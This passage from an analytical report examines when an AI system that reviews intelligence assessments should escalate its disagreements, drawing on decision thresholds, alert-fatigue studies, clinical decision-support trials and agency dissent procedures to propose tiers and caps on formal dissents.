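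The next step is to turn the system's stated confidence into a realistic one. A common method works in log odds:

corrected log odds = b + m × stated log odds,

where the agency chooses b and m to fit the results so far. In the running example, the system says 85%, which is 1.73 in log odds, but is right in 39% of its disagreements, which is −0.46. The correction is a shift of about −2.20, which is exactly the log odds of the draft being right, with the sign reversed. So the system is overconfident because it ignores how good the analysts are. A real system would vary its confidence from case to case, and the fit would show whether its higher figures deserve more trust.

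Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts by adjusting only m. Setting it to 2.2 made the forecasts more extreme and cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They warn against basing such a correction on a small set of forecasts or using one from another organisation. An agency should fit the correction on older cases and check it on newer ones, since any formula will look good on the cases used to choose it.

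Small samples make precision hard to measure. If the true precision is 39%, the measured precision after 50 resolved disagreements could easily be anywhere from 25% to 52%. After 150, the range is still 31% to 46%. If the agency splits 440 disagreements a month evenly among five subjects and three time horizons, each of the 15 groups gets about 29. If a fifth have no clear outcome, as in Canada, about 23 remain. A group would need more than six months to reach 150, plus the time its forecasts take to come due.

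In the meantime, it helps to combine a group's record with the overall record. Tiwari and colleagues give the group's own results a weight of n ÷ (n + 50), where n is the number of resolved cases in the group, and give the remaining weight to the overall results. Suppose the system has won 15 of 25 disagreements about elections (60%) and 39% of all its disagreements. The election record gets a weight of one-third, so the estimate for elections is 46%.

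Tiwari and colleagues' method also leaves the existing forecast unchanged until there are 150 resolved cases in total. An agency could start with the same minimum and also require 50 resolved cases in the relevant group before the system may formally dissent on that subject. These numbers are starting points, because the researchers fixed theirs in advance and didn't show that they were the best ones. Until both minimums are met, the system would keep logging its disagreements to build its record.

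A drawback of the rule is that coups and surprise attacks are rare, so a system might need years to build a record on the subjects where a wrong draft does the most harm. A human reviewer who found the system's argument convincing could still check the evidence herself and then dissent in her own name.

### Evidence the system cannot see

The analyst who drafted an assessment may know more than the AI reviewing it, because intelligence agencies limit their most sensitive reports to named readers and the AI may not be among them. If the analyst calls an attack unlikely because an informant in the general staff says the troops are going home, an AI that sees only satellite images will disagree and probably be wrong.

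Missing evidence can matter more than poor reasoning even when all the evidence is public. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved what four web search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions before the outcomes were known, and had four language models forecast from the saved results. All the models did worse than the market. Where the models trailed the market most, the paper attributes nearly three times as much of the gap to information they had missed as to information they had misread. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

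The system's precision can differ greatly between drafts that rely on restricted reports and drafts that don't. Suppose 500 of the month's 2,000 drafts rely on them, and on those the drafts are right 98% of the time and the system 75%. Overall accuracy is still 90% for the drafts and 85% for the system. If errors are independent within each group, the system is right in only about 8 of the 130 disagreements over those 500 drafts, or 6%. On the other 1,500, it is right in about 168 of 321, or 52%. Its overall precision is still 39%, much higher than in the first group and lower than in the second.

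The agency should mark each judgment that relies on a report the system hasn't read and keep a separate record for those judgments. The mark need not reveal what the report contains. The system should see the mark only after recording its own estimate, because knowing that a secret report exists may hint at the draft's conclusion.

Drafters would have an incentive to overuse the mark, since saying "you haven't seen what I have seen" ends an argument. A restricted report can also be wrong, and few people can challenge it. Someone with access to the report should check whether it answers the system's objection. If the informant in the general staff reported on only one division, the objection about the others still stands.

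## Setting the threshold by stakes and confidence

How sure an AI reviewer should be before it dissents depends on how much a correct dissent would help and how much harm a mistaken one would do. A reviewer that is right in 39% of its disagreements, for example, has good reason to dissent from a draft about a coup but little reason to dissent from one about a cabinet reshuffle.

### The threshold formula

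Let p be the chance that a dissent is right, taken from the system's record in past disagreements. Let B be the benefit if the dissent is right, and C the harm if it is wrong, for example because readers swap a sound judgment for a bad one. A is the attention cost, which readers pay in both cases. The average gain from dissenting is

pB − (1 − p)C − A,

which is above zero when

p > (C + A) ÷ (B + C).

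B is the loss that a correct dissent could avoid, multiplied by the chance that readers act on it. Suppose a wrong draft about a coup would cause a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and readers act on 30% of dissents. B is then 30. If C is 5 and A is 1, the threshold is 6 ÷ 35, or 17%. Dissents from the system that gets 85% of judgments right have an average 39% chance of being right, so a typical one easily passes. A wrong draft about a reshuffle might cause a loss of only 10, which makes B 3 and the threshold 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If B were smaller than A, the threshold would be above 100%, and the system should never dissent on that subject.

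The formula comes from medicine, where doctors must often decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable the disease has to be to justify treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their result, which is that the doctor should treat when the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This threshold equals H ÷ (B + H), which is the dissent formula without the attention cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a further test. The doctor then has two thresholds and orders the test when the probability lies between them.

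Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same reasoning to software that offers help without being asked. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He gave a value to each of the four possible outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants help or doesn't) and calculated the probability at which acting and waiting were equally good. This threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm.

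*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) treats the attention cost of email alerts as a separate term. An alert is worth sending if its expected value exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. Its value is only what the user gains by learning the news now instead of at the next regular inbox check. B should likewise count only the loss that dissenting now would avoid. Even a correct dissent avoids little of the loss if the drafter will receive the decisive report tomorrow anyway, or if an embassy needs two days to evacuate and the attack is one day away.

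Nobody knows exactly what a reader's attention is worth. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of AI agents that interrupt their users with questions, deals with this by calculating the value of attention at which two ways of behaving are equally good. For the coup, a dissent with a 39% chance of being right gains 0.39 × 30 − 0.61 × 5, or about 8.7, before subtracting A, the value of the attention it takes up. An agency that can't tell whether A is 1 or 3 doesn't need to find out, because the dissent is worth making either way.

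The drawback of including the chance that readers act is that the system would dissent less often on the subjects where its readers were most stubborn. If officials were attached to a policy and acted on only 5% of dissents that cast doubt on it, B for a loss of 100 would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 60%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models, warns designers against assuming that they should maximise users' acceptance. A simple safeguard is to use one average chance of action for all subjects.

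### What a dissent costs later dissents

Each dissent may also make readers a little less likely to act on later ones. Suppose one more dissent lowers the chance of action by one percentage point on each of the next 20, and that half of those are right and worth 100 each if readers act. The expected loss is 10 × 100 × 0.01, or 10. This ignores a small benefit, since readers would also act on fewer mistaken dissents. Adding the 10 to the 6 already counted for readers' attention raises the threshold for the coup from 17% to 16 ÷ 35, or 46%, so a disagreement with a 39% chance of being right no longer qualifies. The threshold for the reshuffle becomes 16 ÷ 8, or 200%, so no dissent on it can qualify.

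The one-point fall is a guess, and its cause matters as much as its size. The calculation assumes that correct dissents wear readers down as much as mistaken ones. If only mistaken dissents did so, the 10 would count toward the harm C instead of the attention cost, and the threshold would be 16 ÷ 45, or 36%, for the coup and 16 ÷ 18, or 89%, for the reshuffle. The disagreement with a 39% chance would then qualify.

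There is some evidence for both assumptions. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, confident people seemed to tire of a constant adviser even though its advice was always sound, which suggests that volume alone does harm. Research on public warnings puts more weight on errors and how the authorities handle them. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as readily to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are more likely to weaken their response. An agency might therefore reduce the harm from a mistaken dissent by explaining to readers why it was wrong, but officials who receive several dissents a week are closer to the situation of people who hear repeated false alarms.

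Engineers have long included this effect in models of warning systems. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, presented a method for choosing how sensitive a system should be when people remember how good its earlier alerts were. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how far such memories should raise the threshold. They first worked out the costs in the fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. But up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, and the calculation fails if the villagers stop coming.

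Roulston and Smith then took a simple case in which forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the threshold for issuing them. With a threshold of 30%, for instance, 30% of people respond. If responding costs almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

t × (1 − t²),

where t is the threshold. The first factor is the share of people who respond, and 1 − t² is the share of dangerous events that come with a warning. The product is 0.10 at a threshold of 10%, 0.38 at 58% and 0.17 at 90%. It peaks at 58%, although the usual rule would put the threshold near zero. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify so high a figure.

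A higher threshold helps more when the forecaster can often be confident. In one of their cases, where confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the average cost by more than half. In another, where confident forecasts were rare and people responded only to near-certain ones, raising it saved less than 5%. Coups may be more like the second case. A system that withheld its weaker dissents on coups would keep its readers' trust but would rarely have a strong dissent to issue.

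A more recent model doesn't set a fixed penalty for lost attention. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated a person making a series of decisions. The person was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. An AI could offer advice that was always correct. Each time the advice was redundant, the person's chance of following the AI fell by 30% of its current value, and it rose again when the person made a mistake or the AI prevented one. The AI couldn't observe this chance directly, so it inferred it from the person's results and planned its advice several steps ahead.

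In a run of 100 decisions, the simulated person was right 91% of the time with the planning AI, 85% with one that always gave advice and 77% without advice. The planning AI did better by withholding advice in familiar situations, so that the person would still be listening in unfamiliar ones. The formula always subtracts 10 for a dissent's effect on later ones, whereas in this model that effect depends on how engaged the person is at that moment.

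When the simulated person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise every time rather than sometimes stay silent. So the case for restraint is strongest in an office whose drafts are already good. But Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested the model on people, and they assume that the AI never errs.

### Slight chances of great harm

In the worked example, the loss from a wrong draft about a coup is only 100 times the loss from reading one dissent. The ratio for a surprise attack would be far higher. If the loss is 10,000, B is 3,000 and the threshold is 16 ÷ 3,005, or about 0.5%. That is too low, because about 2% of the drafts that the 85%-accurate system accepts are wrong, so the rule would make it dissent even from drafts it agrees with.

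Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, reached a similar result for Pearl Harbor. They modelled an American navy analyst in late 1941 who hears nothing on the radio from Japan's aircraft carriers and revises her estimate of their position every twelve hours. They treated an alert for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, as one hundred-thousandth as bad as an attack without warning. In the model, the alert came on 2 December, five days before the attack. Yet Manila was a much more likely target in the model, and even on 6 December the estimated probability of an attack on Oahu within the next week was only 2.5%.

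This shows that an unlikely disaster can justify a warning, but the timing depends on costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell had to invent and that they describe as "justified only by the authors' sense of history". Their formula also leaves out the effect of one alert on the next. If the navy's commanders had received an alert for every target with a 2% chance of attack, they might not have put the fleet to sea for this one.

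The 0.5% threshold is too low partly because the harm from a mistaken dissent, C, should grow with the stakes. A false warning of attack could lead a government to mobilise and frighten its neighbour into doing the same. If C is 500 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 511 ÷ 3,500, or 15%.

The later dissents may be equally grave. If the ten correct ones are also worth 10,000 each, a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of action reduces their total expected value by 1,000 instead of 10. With C back at 5, the threshold is 1,006 ÷ 3,005, or 33%. Raising all the stakes further barely changes it, because the benefit of this dissent and the harm to later ones grow together. High stakes therefore justify dissenting at low confidence only when the dissent is much graver than the later ones it might discredit.

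An agency that reserves formal dissent for grave subjects could reasonably set a minimum confidence of about 30%. Very low confidence estimates are hard to check, since it would take hundreds of resolved cases to show that dissents given a 2% chance of being right don't really have a 0.5% chance. Without a minimum, anyone who could inflate the estimate of the stakes could also push almost any dissent through.

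The main objection is that surprise attacks usually look unlikely beforehand. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that planners who count on a clear warning gain a false sense of security, and uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel as examples. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) share part of this concern in *PRISM*, which describes an AI assistant that uses a cost formula to decide when to offer help. They recommend fixed safety rules so that the formula can't suppress critical security warnings.

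Much of this conflict goes away if the agency separates the chance of an attack from the chance that the draft's estimate is wrong. Suppose the draft gives "almost no chance" of an attack, meaning 1–5%, and the system estimates 15%. An attack is unlikely by either estimate, but based on the system's record on similar questions, there may be a 60% chance that the draft's figure is too low. The minimum should apply to that 60%, so that the system could warn of an unlikely disaster without breaking the rule.

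The 15% chance of attack belongs in the benefit, B. If an attack without warning would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 150, and B is 45 when readers act on 30% of dissents. With C at 5 and the other costs at 11, the threshold is 16 ÷ 50, or 32%, and the 60% exceeds it. Also using 15% as p would count the chance of attack twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot.

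The 60% would be hard to establish, however, because surprise attacks are so rare. The agency would have to rely on the system's record with more common events, such as border clashes and mobilisations, and hope that it also holds for surprise attacks.

A grave disagreement that falls short of the minimum is worth re-examining before the system drops it, much as a doctor orders a test when the probability of disease lies between the two thresholds. Fu and colleagues' assistant gave extra reasoning only to the cases closest to its threshold, about 11% of the total. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 83 to 88. Extra reasoning on every case gave 87. An AI reviewer could search for more reports when it has a 25% chance of being right about an attack.

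### Who estimates the stakes

How much a coup would harm the United States depends partly on what its government wants from the country concerned. That is a policy question, so analysts shouldn't settle it. Officials who agree on the facts can still need different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences in a version of the medical formula, in which a patient who gives twice as much weight to the harms of treatment has twice as high a threshold.

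Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving only probabilities. Roulston and Smith recommend this because a yes-or-no warning contains hidden assumptions about what its users stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. An AI reviewer can state its probability in every dissent, but somebody still has to make assumptions about the stakes to decide which disagreements become formal dissents.

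Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst knows the decision-maker's costs and has adopted them, but real analysts may not know them. In an earlier talk, *Revisiting Pearl Harbor with Probabilistic Early Warning*, Blum listed the analyst's incomplete knowledge of the decision-maker's preferences as something to take into account. When Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the papers of senior officials from 1941, they found no discussion of how the cost of putting the fleet on alert compared with the cost of the various attacks Japan might make, so perhaps nobody had compared them.

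An agency should therefore ask the officials who read its work to rate the stakes of each subject before they know the conclusions of the drafts or the system's assessments. Analysts can supply the facts, such as how many people work at an embassy and how long an evacuation would take, but the officials would decide how much worse it is to lose an embassy than to evacuate one unnecessarily. The system would supply only p. If it also rated the stakes, it would be making policy judgments, and a tendency to rate every subject as grave would lower its own thresholds.

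Officials' ratings go out of date, since a quiet border can become important overnight when a government signs a defence treaty. Officials could also give a low rating to any subject on which a dissent would embarrass them, so it matters who has the authority to change the ratings.

### A formula or a table

The formula needs several numbers that nobody has measured, and inaccurate estimates can make it perform worse than a crude rule. Fu and colleagues tried three ways of setting the threshold for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before they had calibrated its probabilities. A fixed threshold of 50% gave an F1 score of 81. A threshold based on the stakes and the model's estimate of whether the user needed help scored 70. One based on the stakes alone scored 47, because the assistant usually stayed silent when the user would have welcomed help.

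After Fu and colleagues trained the model to estimate the probabilities and calibrated it, the assistant scored 87 with the cost formula. The training also improved the model in other ways, so the score isn't due to the formula alone. The test was also small, with 233 clips of computer activity, and AI models did most of the judging. Still, an agency that hasn't calibrated its system would be unwise to trust a finely calculated threshold.

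Doctors seldom use the threshold formula either. Djulbegovic and colleagues say this is because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice.

The alternative is a table with a few levels of stakes and a few of confidence. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* is a precedent, since it combines an approach based on the probability of disease with one based on how much patients value their current health. It also notes that doctors might find thresholds convenient because they only have to judge whether the probability exceeds a figure worked out beforehand.

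Some evidence suggests that both stakes and confidence are necessary. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which aspects of a scientific paper, such as novelty and clarity, people should assess when an AI has already assessed all ten. Their rule chose aspects by combining how much each one mattered to the final score with how much uncertainty the AI's assessment left. Human assessments of three aspects chosen this way predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as human assessments of all ten. Rules based only on importance, or only on disagreement between people and the AI, did substantially worse. However, an AI had extracted the human assessments from existing reviews, so they weren't entirely human, and choosing what people should check is a different task from choosing when to dissent.

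The table below uses the same invented numbers as before: readers act on 30% of dissents, each dissent does 1 unit of harm by taking up attention and 10 by reducing the influence of later dissents, and a mistaken dissent does 5 more. The last four columns show the results at each level of p.

| Stakes | Loss | Threshold from the formula | Under 30% | 30–50% | 50–80% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
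| Low (a cabinet reshuffle) | 10 | None | Log | Log | Log | Log |
| Moderate (a disputed election) | 50 | 80% | Log | Log | Log | Dissent |
| High (a coup) | 100 | 46% | Log | Log | Dissent | Dissent |
| Very high (an attack on the country's own forces) | 300 | 17% | Check further | Dissent | Dissent | Dissent |

The table rounds the 46% up to 50% and replaces the 17% with the 30% minimum. It treats a 49% chance and a 51% chance differently, although the system can't measure its own accuracy that finely. But officials can see the whole policy at a glance and argue about it.

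Officials can also set the thresholds directly, as users of Horvitz's scheduling program could. Horvitz noted that any threshold chosen this way implies some set of values. If officials set the threshold for dissents about disputed elections at 60% instead of 80%, the formula implies that they put the loss at about 72 instead of 50, and someone should ask them whether they intended that.

A table can greatly reduce the number of dissents. Suppose that half of the system's 440 disagreements a month have low stakes, 30% moderate, 15% high and 5% very high, and that each has a 39% chance of being right. Only the 22 with very high stakes become dissents, and about nine of those are right. The other 161 correct objections stay in the log.

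The agency would then have to recalculate the thresholds, because how much a dissent reduces the value of later dissents depends on which ones the agency allows. If the effect of one dissent lasts a month, it reaches about 20 later ones, as the calculation assumed. But each of these is worth 300 when right, instead of 100, and 39% of them are right, instead of half. The loss is therefore about 23 instead of 10. That raises the threshold for an attack from 17% to 31%, so the 22 dissents still qualify. The threshold for a coup rises from 46% to 84%, and the agency would have to change that row of the table.

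## Sorting disagreements into tiers and limiting the total

The table of stakes and confidence leaves all but 22 of the system's 440 monthly disagreements in the log, including about 161 that are right. Many of the correct ones could still help if the analyst who wrote the draft saw them, and a false alarm would waste less of her time than a cabinet secretary's. Intermediate tiers let the system raise a disagreement without sending it to officials.

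### Four tiers

| Tier | Who sees the disagreement | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log | The people who score the system | Nothing |
| Note to the drafter | The analyst who wrote the judgment | Accept or reject it, with a reason, before the paper goes out |
| Note in the product | Everyone who reads the paper | Nothing |
| Formal dissent | The officials who receive the paper | Read it and answer it |

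A note in the product might be a single line under the judgment that gives the system's own estimate, such as 35% where the draft says "likely". Officials can skip the note, but they must reply to a formal dissent.

The analyst needs less confidence to use the lower tiers, because mistakes there do less damage. With the invented numbers behind the earlier table, a formal dissent about a coup needs a 46% chance of being right. If readers act on a note in the product half as often, and the note uses up 2.5 units of attention and influence instead of 11, the threshold falls to 29%. For a note to the drafter, the threshold is about 7% if drafters accept half of the correct notes and a tenth of the mistaken ones, and each note uses up 2 units.

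### Moving a disagreement up or down

Most disagreements that leave the log should go to the drafter first, who may be able to settle them in minutes. She can resolve a disagreement by changing her estimate. If she relied on a report the system hasn't read, and someone with access confirms that it answers the objection, the disagreement goes back to the log.

A disagreement should move up a tier if the stakes rise, if new reporting supports the system's view, or if a second reader from outside the drafting team studies both sides and finds the objection sound. When a paper on an imminent attack has to go out within the hour, there is no time to wait for any of these, and the system should dissent at once.

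The system should not send a note to the drafter's superiors just because she rejected it, since her rejection is evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose the system writes 100 notes, each with a 39% chance of being right, and drafters accept half of the correct notes and a tenth of the mistaken ones. They would reject about 74, and only 26% of those would be right. Escalating every rejected note would therefore give superiors a worse set of objections than the drafters received.

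If the drafter hasn't replied to a note by the deadline, the chance is still 39%, because a missing reply is little evidence of who is right. The note should then go to the second reader, since drafters could otherwise block objections by ignoring them.

### How NASA and the nuclear regulator grade dissent

Two technical agencies, one of them NASA, have long separated ordinary disagreement from the formal kind. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a team member assessing a decision can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and submit a Dissenting Opinion. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* lists milder reactions, such as "I can live with it", and warns that a Dissenting Opinion is "a big deal". The dissent must have a sound rationale and concern something important enough for higher management to review, and the dissenter must specifically ask for it to go on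 record.

NASA renamed this Formal Dissent in 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) keeps the test of importance and explains that a dissent can rise through the levels of management up to the head of the agency. Lower-case "dissenting opinion" now means an informal disagreement, which staff can raise to a Formal Dissent after consulting others and documenting it.

An AI reviewer could meet the first two conditions, which resemble confidence and stakes. The third restrains people because they risk some of their standing when they make the request, but it does not restrain a machine. Requiring a second reader to endorse the objection would restore some of that restraint and give the agency a person accountable for it.

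The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for drafts and for settled positions. An employee who helps to write or review a document can file a non-concurrence before it goes out. Under the NRC's (2020) directive on this procedure, staff should first talk to their supervisors, which ought to resolve most issues. If the document goes to the agency's commissioners, the non-concurrence form is enclosed, and a senior manager decides whether the document itself should mention the disagreement.

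Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can challenge it with a *differing professional opinion*. According to the NRC (2023), an official checks that the opinion is eligible and a panel of knowledgeable employees reviews it. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days, or 77 for an appeal. It has also introduced a rapid procedure that can make the full process unnecessary.

Few people use either procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. Non-concurrences are probably more common, but judging by the scale of an NRC chart, there were no more than about 25 in any year from 2007 to 2019. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year.

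An internal NRC review considered making it harder to file a formal disagreement. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration accepted non-concurrences only for serious operational or legal concerns or for substantive flaws in the process. Harrison (2018) reports in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that the NRC's senior managers wanted to keep filing unrestricted and to match the effort spent on each case to its importance. The agency was apparently still working on this in 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) urged it to keep scaling its responses to safety significance and to develop "off-ramps" that resolve cases without escalation.

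An agency can let anyone log a disagreement when only a few dozen people a year do so. For an AI analyst, it could leave entry to the log unrestricted and limit entry to the tiers that require somebody's time. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach similarly distinguish channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from channels that investigate and resolve it, which exist mostly in technical agencies. In a tiered scheme, a note in the product would serve the first purpose and a formal dissent the second.

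### A traffic light in Nairobi clinics

The closest working example of tiers is AI Consult, a tool used in Kenya. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o to catch mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the tool checks it in the background and shows a colour. A green tick means no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell, but she has to acknowledge a red pop-up before she continues. She may then leave her decision as it is.

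Penda reached this design by trial and error. With the first version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next design had only red pop-ups, but many useful comments weren't serious enough to justify an interruption, so Penda added yellow. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

The tool also triggered red too often. In early tests it flagged missing details in patients' histories, which was not unreasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they documented histories too drastically to satisfy it. Penda loosened this threshold and kept red for more basic omissions, such as missing vital signs.

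*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of its clinicians to use the tool. For the others it ran unseen, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors 13% less common. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

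Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that drew an initial red response fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. It stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who couldn't see the responses. The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned from the interruptions to avoid some of the mistakes that triggered them.

Penda had to do more than introduce the pop-ups to achieve this. Early on, clinicians with the tool left a red response unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who weren't shown the responses. Penda then made the tool faster, had colleagues coach each other, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red response fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians without the tool. Treatment errors were about 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% lower after that.

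So many interruptions were probably tolerable partly because errors were common and the colours reflected how likely an error was. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. In the running example, only 10% of drafts are wrong, so if a system objected to 45% of all drafts, at most 200 of its 900 monthly objections, or 22%, could be right.

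The advice also came early enough to be easy to follow. Penda had considered running the checks only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. An analyst who has defended a judgment in coordination is in a similar position, which is a reason to send notes to drafters as soon as a draft exists. Repeated advice can also teach clinicians habits, such as recording vital signs. Analysts could learn from repeated corrections about sourcing, but probably less from disagreements about particular coups.

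The improvement came with longer visits, typically 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Some of the improvement may be in record-keeping, because the physicians judged written records and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they weren't feeling better.

A larger test of the tool's effect on patients' health was inconclusive. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool again improved diagnoses and treatment plans on paper.

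This time clinicians got no extra incentives to use it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought their choice unjustified in 72%. So frequent interruptions can keep some influence, but even good advice in a well-designed tier may need people to promote it.

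### Tiers need more than a label

Hospitals have also tested tiers on warnings about drugs that interact badly. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) covers 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One centre displayed its alerts differently according to severity, and the other didn't. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 10% at the other.

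Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other, but the 100% isn't evidence of doctors' attention, because the tiered software blocked those orders. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence: doctors accepted 29% of them at the tiered site and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide, suggests that doctors at the tiered site were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. However, the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

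Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later did the opposite. Its old software blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted doctors and required a reason for moderately dangerous ones, and showed the mildest warnings as text on the screen. In 2015 the hospital switched to a commercial system in which all three tiers interrupted the doctor and differed only in colour, icon and label. Doctors saw the alerts in a batch when they signed their orders and could dismiss them all with one click.

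*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders under a new system. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the middle tier. Doctors also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs, so less important alerts in the new system can't fully explain the drop. For citalopram and omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

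The hospital then hid the mildest tier, which halved the interruptions about drug interactions, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, report a similar result from a Baltimore hospital. Removing the middle tier cut the share of orders that triggered an alert from 25.6% to 16.0%, and doctors' acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

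Red type alone probably won't make officials heed a formal dissent if they can dismiss it along with a dozen notes. The tiers have to differ in what they require of the reader and in how often they interrupt. Wright and colleagues also suggest that people who have stopped trusting an alert may not trust it again when alerts become less frequent. That is a reason to start with few formal dissents and add more later.

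### Four ways to cap the total

Thresholds determine which disagreements become formal dissents but don't limit the total. If the agency doubles its output, or the system grows more confident after an update, more disagreements will pass the thresholds, but officials will have the same amount of time to read them.

The simplest cap is a fixed quota, such as 20 formal dissents per month. But a system that files them as they arise may have none left by the 20th of the month. To avoid this, the system could hold its disagreements until Friday, rank them, and send only the five with the highest expected benefit. However, a warning about an attack expected on Wednesday can't wait until Friday, and the sixth-best dissent of a bad week may be more valuable than the best of a quiet one.

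Another approach limits the share of dissents that are false. Statisticians face a similar problem when they test many hypotheses at once, because some will look true by chance. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those a researcher reports. For each test she calculates a *p-value*, the chance of a result at least that strong if there is nothing to find. She ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last position k at which

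p-value ≤ k × q ÷ m,

where q is the share of false findings she will tolerate. She then reports the first k results. Korom and colleagues applied this procedure to the four kinds of clinical error they measured.

For an AI reviewer, the p-value of a disagreement could be the share of past correct drafts from which the reviewer differed by at least as much. With the month's 2,000 judgments and a 30% tolerance for false dissents, the reviewer may issue 100 dissents if the hundredth-smallest p-value is no more than 100 × 0.3 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%. About 1.5% of the 1,800 correct drafts, or 27, would show a gap that large by chance, so about 27 of the 100 dissents would be false.

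This procedure limits errors, not the number of dissents, so the analyst would dissent more in a month when more drafts were wrong. It also treats a disagreement about a coup the same as one about a cabinet reshuffle, and it can't rank results until the whole month's are in. *Alpha-investing*, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, removes the need to wait. The researcher starts with a small allowance for error, uses part of it on each test, and receives more whenever a result is statistically significant, even though nobody yet knows whether the finding is true.

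An agency could use credits to limit dissents and reward only those that prove right. Suppose it grants the system 5 credits a month, deducts 1 for each formal dissent and returns 2 for each correct one. At 39% precision, the average dissent returns 0.78 credits, a net loss of 0.22, so 5 credits allow about 23 dissents a month. They would allow 10 at 25% precision and 50 at 45%. Above 50%, the system would gain more credits than it used, so the agency would still need an upper limit.

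The main drawback of an earned budget is delay. If outcomes take six months to arrive, the system would need a starting balance of about 108 credits to keep issuing 23 dissents a month until the first refunds came in. The system's record in the log could justify that balance.

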